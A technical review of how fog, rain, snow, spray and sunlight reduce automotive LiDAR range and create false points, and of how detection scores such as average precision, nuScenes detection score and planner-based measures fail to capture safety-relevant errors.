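Li and colleagues tested a Velodyne UltraPuck, which has a rated range of 200 metres for a surface with 80% reflectivity. Its range for a truck front with 40% reflectivity would be 141 metres. It would stop detecting this truck at 60 metres when the meteorological optical range (MOR) fell to about 210 metres, and at 130 metres, the distance needed for overtaking, when the MOR fell to 4,800 metres. An MOR of 4,800 metres is only haze, as meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 metres. An object near the limit of the sensor's range can therefore go undetected in air that looks almost clear.

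A stronger laser helps little in dense fog. At an MOR of 50 metres, a LiDAR with a clear-air range of 200 metres reaches only 31 metres. Ten times the pulse energy would raise its clear-air range to more than 600 metres, but its range in this fog to only 44 metres.

### Fog

Fog droplets also send some light straight back to the sensor. In *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues therefore calculate two echoes for each pulse, a short one from the solid object and a drawn-out one from the fog in front of it. The fog echo peaks close to the sensor because light from nearby droplets travels a short way and loses little strength. If the solid object is far away or dark, the fog echo can be stronger than the object's. A sensor that reports only the strongest echo then records a false point in mid-air and none on the object.

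In one real recording made in fog, a hill rose to the left of the road and open space lay behind a guardrail on the right. False points from the fog appeared only on the right, because the hill returned stronger echoes than the fog did. A fog chamber may therefore understate the number of false points on an open road, though it is well suited to measuring lost range. The chamber of the French agency Cerema, for example, is about 30 metres long, so its walls and targets return strong echoes that an open road would not.

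Li and colleagues filled this chamber with fog at a visibility of 10 metres, let it evaporate, and recorded the visibility at which each beam first gave the correct distance. One beam, aimed at a board with 5% reflectivity 15 metres away, first did so at a visibility of 77 metres, whereas the formula above gives 37. Until then the beam had returned distances that were far too short, so the competing fog echo probably explains much of the difference, and moisture on the board may explain some of it. Road signs at the same distance already appeared in full at a visibility of 15 metres. On a car, the number plate appeared first and the tyres and windows last.

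They also trained a statistical model to predict this visibility from distance and reflectivity. For the darkest surfaces at 25 to 30 metres, its predictions were off by 32 metres on average, even after they excluded the cases they counted as failures. Data like these would make it hard to defend a single visibility limit for the LiDAR.

Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four 905-nanometre sensors in the same chamber. A person carried a board with 90% reflectivity along the chamber to find the distance at which each sensor lost it. Below an MOR of 40 metres, every sensor lost the board at less than 25 metres. This agrees well with the formula, which gives 23 metres at an MOR of 40 metres for the two Velodyne models, rated at 120 metres for an 80% surface. The board was wet and faced the sensor, which can add a mirror-like reflection, so a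 dry board might disappear sooner. People reflect much less light than the board. According to the survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a LiDAR in another chamber detected a person only up to 13 metres away when visibility was 17 metres, and up to 47 metres away when it was 162 metres.

Apart from one older model, the sensors Bijelic and colleagues tested differed in range by no more than half a metre, but they produced very different amounts of clutter near the car. The same contrast appears outdoors. In *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022) ran three LiDARs side by side on an airfield in Darmstadt for six months, with weather instruments next to them and boards with 50% reflectivity 50, 58 and 66 metres away.

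| What Linnhoff and colleagues measured | Blickfeld Cube 1 | Ouster OS1-32 | Velodyne VLP-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility below which fog causes false points | 2,500 m | 800 m | Almost none at any visibility |
| Distance of most false points in fog | 3 to 10 m | 0.2 to 0.5 m | – |
| Beams with a false point in the heaviest rain (median) | Over 20% | Similar to the Velodyne | About 0.15% |
| Distance of most false points in rain | 3 to 14 m | 0.2 to 2.5 m | 0.5 to 18 m |
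| Boards lost in rain | 66 m, at about 70 mm/h | 66 m, at about 70 mm/h | All three, at about 50 mm/h |
| False points towards a low sun | Yes | None | Yes, from about 20,000 lux |

All three sensors use the same measuring principle and similar wavelengths. Linnhoff and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to signal processing, which only the manufacturers know in detail. False points measured with one LiDAR therefore can't stand in for those of another.

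The share of beams that hit the boards fell rapidly at a visibility of around 2,000 metres, which is surprising because even the farthest board should still return 82% of its clear-air signal in such light fog. Perhaps the boards were already near the limit of what these sensors could detect. The visibility readings may also be wrong for the air in front of the boards, because the fog instrument faced the opposite way and gave only one value per minute, while the number of false points changed much faster.

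### Rain

According to figures that Teufel and colleagues cite, a cubic metre of fog contains about 100 million droplets and a cubic metre of rain about a thousand drops. A laser beam that widens to 10 centimetres at 50 metres meets some 13 million droplets in fog, but only 130 drops in rain. Fog therefore weakens neighbouring beams about equally, whereas in rain chance partly determines which beams lose their echo. A raindrop has the most effect close to the sensor, where the beam is narrow. If the beam is a centimetre wide, a drop 3 millimetres across covers almost a tenth of it and may reflect enough light to create a false point.

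The fog formula would exaggerate the loss in rain. Smith and colleagues explain that raindrops scatter much of the laser light forwards, so a calculated extinction coefficient may overstate how much energy the beam loses. Linnhoff and colleagues found that hits on the boards began to decline at around 10 mm/h, but two sensors still detected the 50- and 58-metre boards at every rain rate recorded. Rain that heavy is uncommon in Europe but does occur. Smith and colleagues recorded a peak of 112 mm/h at the test site in Cardington, England.

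Rain is also hard to produce artificially. In *LIBRE*, Carballo, Lambert and colleagues (2020) drove ten LiDARs, one after another, through a 200-metre chamber in Japan with artificial rain at 30 and 80 mm/h. Most of the sensors recorded the water under the sprinklers as vertical pillars. A detector tested on such data might report posts that natural rain would not produce. The team concluded that rain creates false obstacles but does not weaken reflections. That judgement was qualitative, and it conflicts with the loss of the boards in Darmstadt, where the light crossed at least 50 metres of natural rain.

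Natural rain can change too quickly for a single rate to describe a recording well. Linnhoff and colleagues saw the rain rate rise from 4 to more than 10 mm/h and fall back within 20 seconds, and the number of false points from the Velodyne sensor rose and fell with it. If a tester labels a whole minute with its average rate, the frames with the most false points are labelled with a rate that is too low.

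### Snow in the air and on the car

Snowflakes are larger than fog droplets and reflect light well, so they show up as scattered points and small clusters near the sensor. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) applied filters to recordings from Michigan's Upper Peninsula and estimated that snow made up 9% of the points in an average frame and 28% in the worst.

The snowfall rate, measured in millimetres of melted water per hour, is a poor predictor of the number of false points. Linnhoff and colleagues found that the ratio of false points to snowfall rate was around 100 on one day and less than 5 on another. They suspect differences in the size and wetness of the flakes, or snow on the sensor's cover. A test plan for snow therefore needs to include at least the type of snow as well as the rate. The snowfall had no noticeable effect on hits on the boards, but the rates were low and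 there were only three snow events.

Snow that settles on a car can strengthen the car's LiDAR echo. Clean paint reflects partly like a mirror, so a beam that hits it at a slant mostly bounces away from the sensor. A layer of snow scatters the light in all directions and makes the car slightly bigger. In controlled measurements with LiDARs of four wavelengths and resolutions, Yang and Bos found that snow-covered vehicles returned more and stronger points than clean ones. Teufel and colleagues also found that snow-covered roads returned about 25% more intensity than clear ones. A recording labelled "heavy snow" usually contains both airborne snow, which adds noise, and settled snow, which makes parked cars easier to detect.

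### Spray, wet surfaces and the sensor cover

Tyres throw up spray from a wet road, often after the rain has stopped. The plume is short, so it removes less light than widespread fog. If it is 10 metres long and as dense as fog with an MOR of 50 metres, 30% of the signal from an object behind it still gets through (exp(−2 × 0.06 × 10)). The false points it creates are probably a greater problem for the following vehicle than the lost signal. The plume moves along the road at the speed of the truck producing it, as a real object would, whereas falling snow changes position from frame to frame. Bijelic and colleagues cite a comparable case from off-road driving, in which laser sensors detected dust clouds and lost the obstacles behind them.

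Water also changes the surfaces that LiDAR measures. A thin film weakens the diffuse reflection, the light that a surface scatters in all directions, which is why wet asphalt looks darker. Teufel and colleagues assume a loss of 10% for wet surfaces in their simulation, based on earlier work. With more water, the road reflects like a mirror at shallow angles. The beam then bounces forwards, and either the sensor receives no point from the road or the beam hits another object and returns by the same route. For example, a beam from a sensor 2 metres above the road might hit a puddle 20 metres ahead, bounce up and hit a car 10 metres farther on, 1 metre above the ground. The sensor calculates the position as if the beam had travelled in a straight line, so it places the point about 30 metres away and 1 metre below the road.

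Water or dirt on the sensor's cover affects measurements at every distance, because all the light passes through the cover on the way out and back. A drop can also bend the beam, so that a point appears in the wrong direction. Linnhoff and colleagues fitted a roof above their sensors to exclude these effects, though strong wind could still blow water and snow onto the covers. Cars have no such roof, so road tests measure the combined effect of the weather and the state of the cover. *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* treats contamination of the cover as a separate condition, alongside heat, cold and direct sunlight.

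Smith and colleagues tried to separate these effects at Cardington. They ran several sensors continuously for two years, alongside an instrument that measured only the loss of light in the air. They recorded 206 hours with visibility below 1,000 metres and 1,062 hours of rain. Sensor performance correlated with rain rate and visibility in several cases, but wet windows and wet targets complicated the relationship. They conclude that it is problematic to specify how severe weather must be before a sensor becomes untrustworthy. This makes it difficult to define an ODD, which needs such a limit.

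### Other wavelengths and multiple returns

Most of the LiDARs in these tests work at 850 to 905 nanometres. Some manufacturers use 1,550 instead, mainly because the front of the eye absorbs this light before it reaches the retina, so eye-safety limits allow stronger pulses. The longer wavelength by itself adds little range in fog. Bijelic and colleagues cite laboratory measurements in which attenuation did not depend on wavelength between 600 and 1,500 nanometres when visibility was below 500 metres, although the test chamber was very small and 1,550 nanometres lies just outside the tested range. Any advantage in fog would therefore come from the extra power, which has a modest effect, as calculated above. Liquid water also absorbs light far more strongly at 1,550 nanometres than at 905, which is a disadvantage when the target or the sensor cover is wet. Lasers and detectors for 1,550 nanometres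 also cost more.

Reporting several returns per pulse addresses the fog echo more directly. If the sensor also outputs the last return, it can record the car behind the fog point. In tests by Bijelic and colleagues, the last returns matched the clear scene better than the strongest ones did. But Hahner and colleagues still found many fog points among the last returns, and Linnhoff and colleagues obtained few second returns from their boards, at most 0.3% of the clear-weather hits in fog and, with one exception, at most 4% in rain. An additional return doesn't help if the object's echo is weaker than the noise. All the adjustments Bijelic and colleagues tried gained only a few metres of range.

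In fog, the automatic power control of one Velodyne model ran the laser at level 5 of 7 on average, although more power would have increased the range. Bijelic and colleagues suspect that strong echoes from nearby droplets caused the control to reduce it.

### Daylight and darkness

Unlike a camera, which needs light from the sun or lamps, a LiDAR times the echo of its own pulse, so darkness does not weaken its signal. Sunlight adds noise at the receiver because it contains infrared light at the LiDAR's wavelength. Raising the detection threshold reduces the number of false points caused by random noise peaks, but it also discards weak echoes.

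Ordinary daylight has little effect. Linnhoff and colleagues detected no influence of ambient brightness on point intensity in any of their three sensors. But when the sun was in the field of view, which happens mainly when it is low, two of the sensors recorded false points, mostly within 3 degrees of the sun's direction and at distances across their whole range. Both also recorded false points in the direction of a parked car that reflected the sun.

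Carballo and colleagues observed lost points instead. They drove towards a xenon lamp that produced 200,000 lux at the sensor, and near the brightest spot they received almost no data from the targets, the road or the wall ahead. They do not expect such strong light at the horizon, but note that it might reach a LiDAR mounted at a steep tilt.

Night can still affect test results indirectly. Fog at Cardington formed mainly through cooling on still nights, so night-time recordings from such a place would contain more fog than daytime ones. A detector might then score worse at night because of the fog rather than the darkness. A fair comparison of day and night requires recordings with similar visibility and traffic.

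### From damaged points to wrong boxes

The detector receives the damaged point cloud with the false points unmarked. If too few real points remain on an object, the detector misses it, as in the motorway example. Yang and Bos compared possible causes of misses in the Michigan recordings, using five detectors trained in clear weather. The number of points on the car and the car's distance were most strongly related to whether the detectors found it. The amount of falling snow had almost no relationship with detection once a statistical model accounted for the other factors.

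That finding explains why the detectors missed fewer cars in frames with heavier snow. The cars in those frames had more points on average, although they were not significantly closer. Snow on the bodywork could plausibly explain the extra points, as could flakes that fall inside a car's box. Other differences between the recordings could also have contributed, such as fewer cars being hidden behind others on the snowiest days. To isolate the effect of falling snow, Yang and Bos filtered it out of the frames and ran the detectors again. Average precision rose by a mean of 6.72%, so the falling snow had impaired detection, but the extra points on the cars had masked this. Filtering made almost no difference on Canadian recordings with less snow, for which Yang and Bos had first fine-tuned the detectors on other filtered frames from the same dataset.

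Fog thins out an object unevenly. In the chamber, a mannequin's dark lower half disappeared before its brighter upper half, and a car's number plate stayed visible longer than its tyres and windows. The detector receives a shape that was rare in its training data, such as a torso without legs or a small bright patch at bumper height. Removing points at random from a clear frame would not reproduce this.

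False points can produce phantom boxes when they form a cluster roughly the size of an object, as they might in a plume of spray or at the edge of a fog patch. In the snowy recordings, most false detections were boxes on the background rather than badly placed boxes on real cars. A single false point can also distort the features the network computes. In PointPillars, one snowflake above a car's bonnet shifts the average position in its pillar, which changes the offsets of all the real points there. The network then keeps the largest value of each feature in the pillar, and some of these may come from the snowflake. The original settings allow at most 12,000 pillars per frame, and if there are more, the software picks 12,000 at random. Yang and Bos counted up to 19,386 snow points in a frame, enough in principle to displace some pillars that contain real points.

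A detector can misplace a box when enough points remain to detect an object but too few to show its outline. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) measures this loss by the spread of the points inside a vehicle's box, which is small if only the number plate returns light. Suppose fog hides all of a 12-metre trailer except its plate and rear reflectors, and the detector puts a 4-metre car box there. Even with the correct width and height, the IoU is only 4/12 = 0.33, so the result counts as one false detection and one miss. Yet the rear of the box is in the right place, so a car following the trailer would brake in time. If the detector instead placed the box a few metres behind the true front of an oncoming truck, the planner would overestimate the gap for overtaking.

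## Scoring the detector: what average precision and recall measure and miss

Average precision (AP), the usual score in published detector tests, is calculated from counts of correct, false and missed detections. Most of its weaknesses as safety evidence come from this calculation, which is worked through by hand below.

### Average precision for ten cars

Suppose there are ten annotated cars and the detector outputs ten boxes. The evaluation software sorts the boxes by confidence and works down the list. It pairs each box with the unmatched car it overlaps most, and counts the box as correct if the IoU reaches the required value, which is 0.7 for cars in the widely used KITTI dataset. After each box, the software updates precision and recall for the list so far. In a real test, the list contains the boxes from all frames.

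| Rank | Confidence | IoU | Result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | Correct | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 | Correct | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.81 | Correct | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0 | Wrong | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.79 | Correct | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.74 | Correct | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.58 | Wrong | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.76 | Correct | 0.75 | 0.6 |
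| 9 | 0.41 | 0 | Wrong | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.72 | Correct | 0.70 | 0.7 |

The box at rank 7 is on a real car but badly placed, and two other cars have no box at all. On a graph of precision against recall, the curve drops at every wrong box and partly recovers at the next correct one. Interpolation smooths out this sawtooth by using, at each recall *r*, the highest precision reached at that recall or any higher one:

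*ρ*(*r*) = max precision(*r*′) over all *r*′ ≥ *r*.

Here *ρ* is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.3, then 0.83 up to 0.5, 0.75 up to 0.6 and 0.70 up to 0.7. Above 0.7 it is 0, because the detector never gets that far. AP is the mean of *ρ* over a fixed set of recall levels. KITTI originally used eleven levels, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which gives

AP₁₁ = (4 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.833 + 0.75 + 0.70) / 11 = 0.647.

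The current version uses 40 levels, from 1/40 to 1:

AP₄₀ = (12 × 1.00 + 8 × 0.833 + 4 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.70) / 40 = 0.612.

With a required IoU of 0.5, the box at rank 7 would count as correct and AP₄₀ would be 0.73. An AP is therefore hard to interpret without the required IoU and the number of recall levels.

AP₄₀ can never exceed *R*, the highest recall that the detector reaches, because *ρ* is 0 at every level above *R* and at most 1 at the others, which make up no more than a fraction *R* of the 40. The eleven-level version can exceed *R* because it includes a recall of 0. A detector that finds one car in a thousand, with its most confident box, scores 1/11. This matches the inflation of about 9% that *RefinedMPL* (2019) mentions, which occurs even when a box barely matches a car. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2019) proposed the 40 levels to remove this flaw, and *MonoSIM*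 (2022) dates KITTI's switch to them to 8 October 2019. Scores from before that date are not comparable with later ones.

Raising the IoU threshold cannot increase recall for the same boxes, because every pair that reaches 0.7 also reaches 0.5. If a table shows higher recall at 0.7 than at 0.5, or an AP₄₀ above the highest recall at the same IoU, it contains an error or mixes different settings. A later section applies these checks to the simulated dataset of Patel and Jung.

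### What KITTI and nuScenes count

KITTI's current benchmark page, *Object Detection Evaluation*, lists 7,481 point clouds for training and 7,518 for testing. KITTI scores detection at three levels of difficulty. *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* defines these levels using the camera image, even for a detector that uses only the point cloud.

| Level | Minimum height of the box in the image | Worst occlusion allowed | Most of the object outside the image |
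|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 pixels | Fully visible | 15% |
| Moderate | 25 pixels | Partly occluded | 30% |
| Hard | 25 pixels | Difficult to see | 50% |

KITTI's official ranking uses the moderate difficulty level. At the hard level, people failed to recognise about 2% of the annotated objects, so KITTI treats 98% as the upper limit on recall. AP₄₀ has the same limit. The difficulty levels are not defined by weather, so results at the hard level do not show how a detector performs in rain or fog.

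The height limit also restricts the distance at which objects count. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a car 1.5 metres high shrinks to 40 pixels at 27 metres and to 25 pixels at 43 metres. Beyond 43 metres, it does not count at any difficulty level. The truck in the overtaking example, 3.5 metres high and 130 metres away, would be 19 pixels high, so it would not count either.

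nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, matches boxes without using IoU. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, explain that a detection counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the annotated centre. The benchmark calculates AP for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, considers only objects within 50 metres, and leaves out the part of the curve where precision or recall is below 0.1. In their tests on cars, the best LiDAR detector scored 0.72 at the half-metre limit and 0.89 at 4 metres, while a camera-based detector went from 0.12 to 0.80. At 4 metres, a box can count as correct with almost no overlap with the car.

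The benchmark's main ranking uses the nuScenes detection score (NDS). Half of it is the mean AP over ten classes of object, and the other half describes the quality of the matched boxes:

NDS = ½ · [mean AP + average of (1 − min(1, error))].

The average covers errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. Missed objects have no such errors, so they lower only the first half of the score.

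### What the scores leave out

AP and recall give every annotated object the same weight. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cars, 100 of them within 20 metres. If the detector misses 30 more cars, recall falls by three percentage points wherever they are, but if all 30 are within 20 metres, recall for cars in that range falls by 30 points. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, removed five cars from the ground-truth boxes in each scene. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) was about the same whether the removed cars were near or distant, and whether they were fast or slow.

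IoU ignores the direction of an error. If a 4-metre-long box is 0.7 metres too far forward or back, but otherwise perfect, the IoU is (4 − 0.7)/(4 + 0.7) = 0.70, right at KITTI's limit. A box placed too close to the automated vehicle makes it brake a little early, while one placed too far away makes the gap look 0.7 metres longer than it is. A lengthwise shift of up to 17.6% of the box's length passes, so the permitted error grows with the object and reaches 2.1 metres for a 12-metre trailer.

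Recall also doesn't measure how long a miss lasts. Ten cars in view for ten seconds, at ten frames a second, produce 1,000 annotated boxes. A recall of 90% could mean that the detector misses each car in ten scattered frames, or that it misses one car in all 100. Tracking software, which links boxes from frame to frame, can bridge a single missing frame but can't supply a car that never had a box. In fog, misses are not independent, because the same few points are missing in frame after frame. Five misses in a row are therefore more likely than the 1 in 100,000 chance, from a given frame, that independent misses with a probability of 10% would give. A tester therefore also needs the longest run of misses for each object, or the distance at which its box first becomes stable.

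AP covers all confidence thresholds, but a vehicle uses only one. In the table above, a threshold of 0.5 gives a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.6. If fog halved every confidence score, the order of the boxes and the AP would stay the same, but the highest score would be 0.475 and the vehicle would discard every box. Real fog lowers some scores more than others, so AP would probably change too, but AP alone cannot show whether a threshold chosen in clear weather still works. Patel and Jung instead limit the share of wrong detections at the threshold in use, as a later section describes.

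Recall leaves out objects that nobody annotated. Suppose a foggy scene contains twelve cars and the annotators, looking at the same sparse point cloud as the detector, mark ten. The detector finds nine of these and one of the other two. Measured precision and recall are both 0.9. But every box is on a car, so true precision is 1.0 and true recall is 10/12, or 0.83. Patel and Jung show a distant KITTI detection that counts as wrong, though they cannot rule out an unannotated object under it. KITTI's difficulty filter has a similar effect, because a detection smaller than the minimum size, or in an area marked "don't care", does not count as false.

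A score for the whole dataset can hide poor performance in a rare condition. If a detector finds 95% of 9,900 cars in clear air but only 20% of 100 cars in fog, its overall recall is 94.3%. It would be 95% if the detector performed equally well in fog. Scoring each condition separately would expose the difference, but the scores isolate the effect of the condition only if the traffic is comparable. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) splits the results of entries to the nuScenes detection challenge by condition. A LiDAR detector called Noah had a mean AP of 0.65 overall, 0.56 in rain and 0.39 at night. Darkness does not weaken a LiDAR's signal, so the low figure at night probably comes from a different mix of objects and places. Part of the drop in rain could have the same cause.

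### Comparing planned paths

One way to weight errors by their consequences is to run a planner twice, once with the true boxes and once with the detector's, and compare the results. Philion and colleagues do this with a neural network that outputs a probability for each place where the vehicle could be a moment later. Their measure is the planning KL-divergence (PKL), named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

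PKL = Σ *D*(*p*(*x* | true boxes) ‖ *p*(*x* | detected boxes)), summed over the next four seconds,

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) · ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)).

In a simplified case, the planner has two options, braking and driving on. With a slow car ahead, it gives braking a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses the car, that probability falls to 0.1, and the divergence is 0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln(1/9) = 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car that does not affect the plan, the divergence is 0. Perfect detection always gives 0, and larger values are worse.

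The network divides the surroundings into 30-centimetre cells and uses a map and the boxes from the last two seconds. Philion and colleagues trained it on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths in nuScenes, so nobody had to specify which errors matter. PKL rose more when they removed near or fast cars than when they removed distant or slow ones. They also selected 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS differed on which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. Paid online participants agreed with PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. However, some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task, and their opinions don't measure crash risk.

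Guo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between PKL and mean AP across all the challenge entries, but only 0.47 among detectors with a mean AP above 0.45. AP therefore separates good detectors from poor ones, but is much less useful for choosing among good ones when the choice should depend on the planned path. PKL also depends on the confidence threshold. Noah's median PKL was 0.64 with a threshold of 0.5 for cars, 2.02 without a threshold, and 3.60 at 0.9, where the detector discards many real cars.

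PKL is harder to use for comparing weather conditions because it partly measures how difficult the driving was. Noah's median PKL was 0.65 overall, 0.98 in rain and 0.25 at night, even though its mean AP was lowest at night. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is easier at night because there are fewer objects. When the vehicle was standing still, the median was only 0.14.

The method assumes that other road users do not react during those four seconds, and that the network plans as the real vehicle would. Its grid also ends 60 metres ahead, so this version would give no penalty for missing the oncoming truck at 130 metres.

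PKL does not measure safety directly either. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) point out in *Object criticality for safer navigation* that it measures how far a plan is from the one made with true boxes, and that even a small difference can be unsafe. On ten nuScenes sequences, they found a median PKL of 22.7 for a LiDAR detector with an AP of 0.45, and 0.99 for a camera-based detector with an AP of 0.32. They conclude that AP is a poor guide to how well a detector supports driving. But the LiDAR detector's mean PKL was 79, while Guo and colleagues cite a mean of about 55 on the validation set for a detector that outputs nothing. A result worse than no detection could come from wrong headings or speeds, or from a mistake in converting the boxes, so it needs checking before anyone generalizes from it.

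### Distance to the near surface

To keep a safe gap, a vehicle needs to know where the nearest surface of an object is. Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, measure the error in this position directly and need no planner. They draw one line through the vehicle in its direction of travel and another across it. The sideways distance to an object is the shortest distance from its outline to the line of travel, and the lengthwise distance is the shortest distance to the crossing line. For each direction,

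error = true distance − distance according to the detector.

A positive error means the box extends past the object towards the vehicle, and a negative one means part of the object lies outside the box. The support distance error (SDE) is the larger of the two absolute values. In the earlier example of the trailer in fog, the short box has an IoU of 0.33 but a lengthwise error of zero, since its rear is in the right place. The two 0.7-metre shifts give errors of +0.7 and −0.7. Because SDE uses absolute values, a tester who wants to distinguish the two shifts has to keep the signed errors.

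Deng and colleagues tested the idea on driving recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset. They looked for moments when either an object's true shape or the box predicted by the PV-RCNN detector overlapped an enlarged outline of the recording vehicle. When both overlapped it, the mean IoU was 0.903. When only one did, the mean IoU was 0.904, so IoU did not distinguish correct warnings from wrong ones. The mean SDE was 11 centimetres when both overlapped and 16 centimetres when only one did.

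SDE applies only to objects that have a box, so Deng and colleagues also calculate an AP that counts a detection as correct if its SDE is below 20 centimetres. Another version of this AP weights each object by 1/*d*³, where *d* is its distance. PointPillars scored well below PV-RCNN on ordinary AP (0.720 against 0.797) but slightly above it on the weighted version (0.817 against 0.808).

The weighting is based on the assumption that closer objects are more important, so an object 10 metres away counts 216 times as much as one 60 metres away. This may suit a car park, but on a motorway the most important object can be a vehicle 60 metres ahead. Establishing an object's true shape is also difficult in bad weather. Deng and colleagues assemble the shape from the LiDAR points in all frames that show the object, but in persistent fog all of those frames may lack the same parts.

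### Braking zones and criticality weights

A tester can also restrict recall to the objects for which the vehicle would have to brake. The distance needed to avoid hitting an object ahead is approximately

*d* = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*),

where *v* is the speed at which the vehicle approaches it, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. With a reaction time of one second, a vehicle at 60 km/h needs 37 metres to stop for a stationary car at 7 m/s², and 51 metres at 4 m/s² on a wet road. At 130 km/h the distances are 129 and 199 metres. A stationary car 45 metres ahead is therefore inside the zone on a wet road, even at 60 km/h, but too small in the image to count in KITTI.

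Suppose a recording contains 200 objects, 12 of them inside the zone, and the detector misses 10 objects, 3 of them in the zone. Recall is 95% overall and 75% in the zone. With only 12 objects in the zone, each additional miss lowers recall there by about eight percentage points, so measuring it reliably requires much more data. Recall in the zone also depends on the assumed deceleration and on how the other road users behave.

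Researchers have proposed several measures along these lines. Ceccarelli and Montecchi list one that defines zones in which accurate perception is mandatory, one that looks for the distance up to which a detector finds every pedestrian, and one that sorts objects into imminent, potential and no collision. Their own method uses continuous weights. It assumes that the vehicle and the object keep their present velocities, and calculates the present distance *d*, the smallest distance *r* at which they will pass each other, and the time Δ*t* until then. Each gives a value between 0 and 1, for example

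*κ*_d = max(0, 1 − (*d* / *D*max)²),

and the other two have the same form, with their own limits *R*max and *T*max. The object's criticality combines all three:

*κ* = 1 − (1 − *κ*_d)(1 − *κ*_r)(1 − *κ*_t).

Ceccarelli and Montecchi use limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds in one of their examples. With these limits, a parked car 25 metres away, which the vehicle will pass 3 metres to the side at 60 km/h, has a criticality above 0.99. A car 25 metres directly ahead, moving at exactly the vehicle's speed, has a criticality of only 0.31, because the method sets *κ*_r and *κ*_t to zero when there is no relative movement. If the car ahead is even slightly slower, *r* is zero and the criticality jumps to 1. The weights are therefore a crude guide when a car ahead could brake at any moment.

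Safety-weighted recall replaces the count of objects by their criticality:

*R*_S = Σ *κ*′ of detected objects / Σ *κ* of all true objects.

The numerator uses *κ*′, which comes from the detector's own estimates of position and speed, so an overestimate can hide a miss. If two cars each have a true criticality of 0.5, and the detector misses one and rates the other at 0.9, then *R*_S is 0.9 although the detector found only half the cars. Reliability-weighted precision, the matching measure for false detections, would fall to 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, so a tester has to report both.

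Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors at 1,500 combinations of the three limits. The order of the detectors differed from the AP ranking in 567 combinations with a matching distance of 0.5 metres, and in 1,425 with a distance of 4 metres. The score differences are often tiny. In one setting, the detector with the highest AP scored 0.889 against 0.886 for its closest rival, but 0.926 against the rival's 0.929 in the weighted version. A different selection of scenes could reverse such an order. The choice of limits still influences which detector comes first, so developers should fix the limits from the application before they see any scores.

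In their 2024 paper, Ceccarelli and Montecchi tried using criticality in the vehicle itself, keeping every box with high criticality even if its confidence was low. In one scene this recovered a bus that the usual threshold had discarded, and the planned path moved closer to the correct one. But PKL did not improve over all ten sequences, because the planner also received many detections of objects that did not exist.

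### Offline scores and driving results

A better score on any of these measures does not by itself show that a vehicle will have fewer collisions. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained eight types of LiDAR detector and saved each after 36 and 72 hours, giving 16 versions. They ran each version on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic, using the same tracking and planning software. They then calculated how closely the offline scores correlated with the driving results.

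| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| AP | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| AP weighted by heading accuracy | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Difference at the end of the planned paths | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The table omits the sign of each correlation. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with deductions for collisions and traffic violations. When Schreier and colleagues weighted AP by the inverse of distance, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, but its correlation with the driving score fell. They explain that the weighting favours cautious vehicles, which complete less of the route.

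These results support AP more than its critics might expect, and they count against relying on planner-based measures alone. But if the 16 detector versions are treated as independent, the 95% interval around AP's correlation of 0.81 runs from about 0.5 to 0.93, so NDS's lead could easily be due to chance. The half-trained versions also widen the range of quality, which tends to raise correlations, much as the weak entries did in the comparison by Guo and colleagues. All 16 versions used one planner, which received the lane and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator. The study compares detectors with one another, so it does not show that losing ten points of AP to fog would cause as many extra collisions as losing ten points to shorter training.

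More recent studies of this kind score whole driving systems rather than detectors, but they reveal a problem that also affects detector tests. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight systems on NAVSIM, which rates planned paths on recorded scenes, and on Bench2Drive, where the software drives in simulation. The usual distance errors between planned and recorded paths had no reliable relationship with driving quality (a rank correlation of −0.36, p = 0.43). NAVSIM's combined score, which includes safety, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with it. The score's collision component reached only 0.45 because nearly all the systems were close to the maximum, and even a relevant safety measure cannot reliably rank systems that score almost the same.

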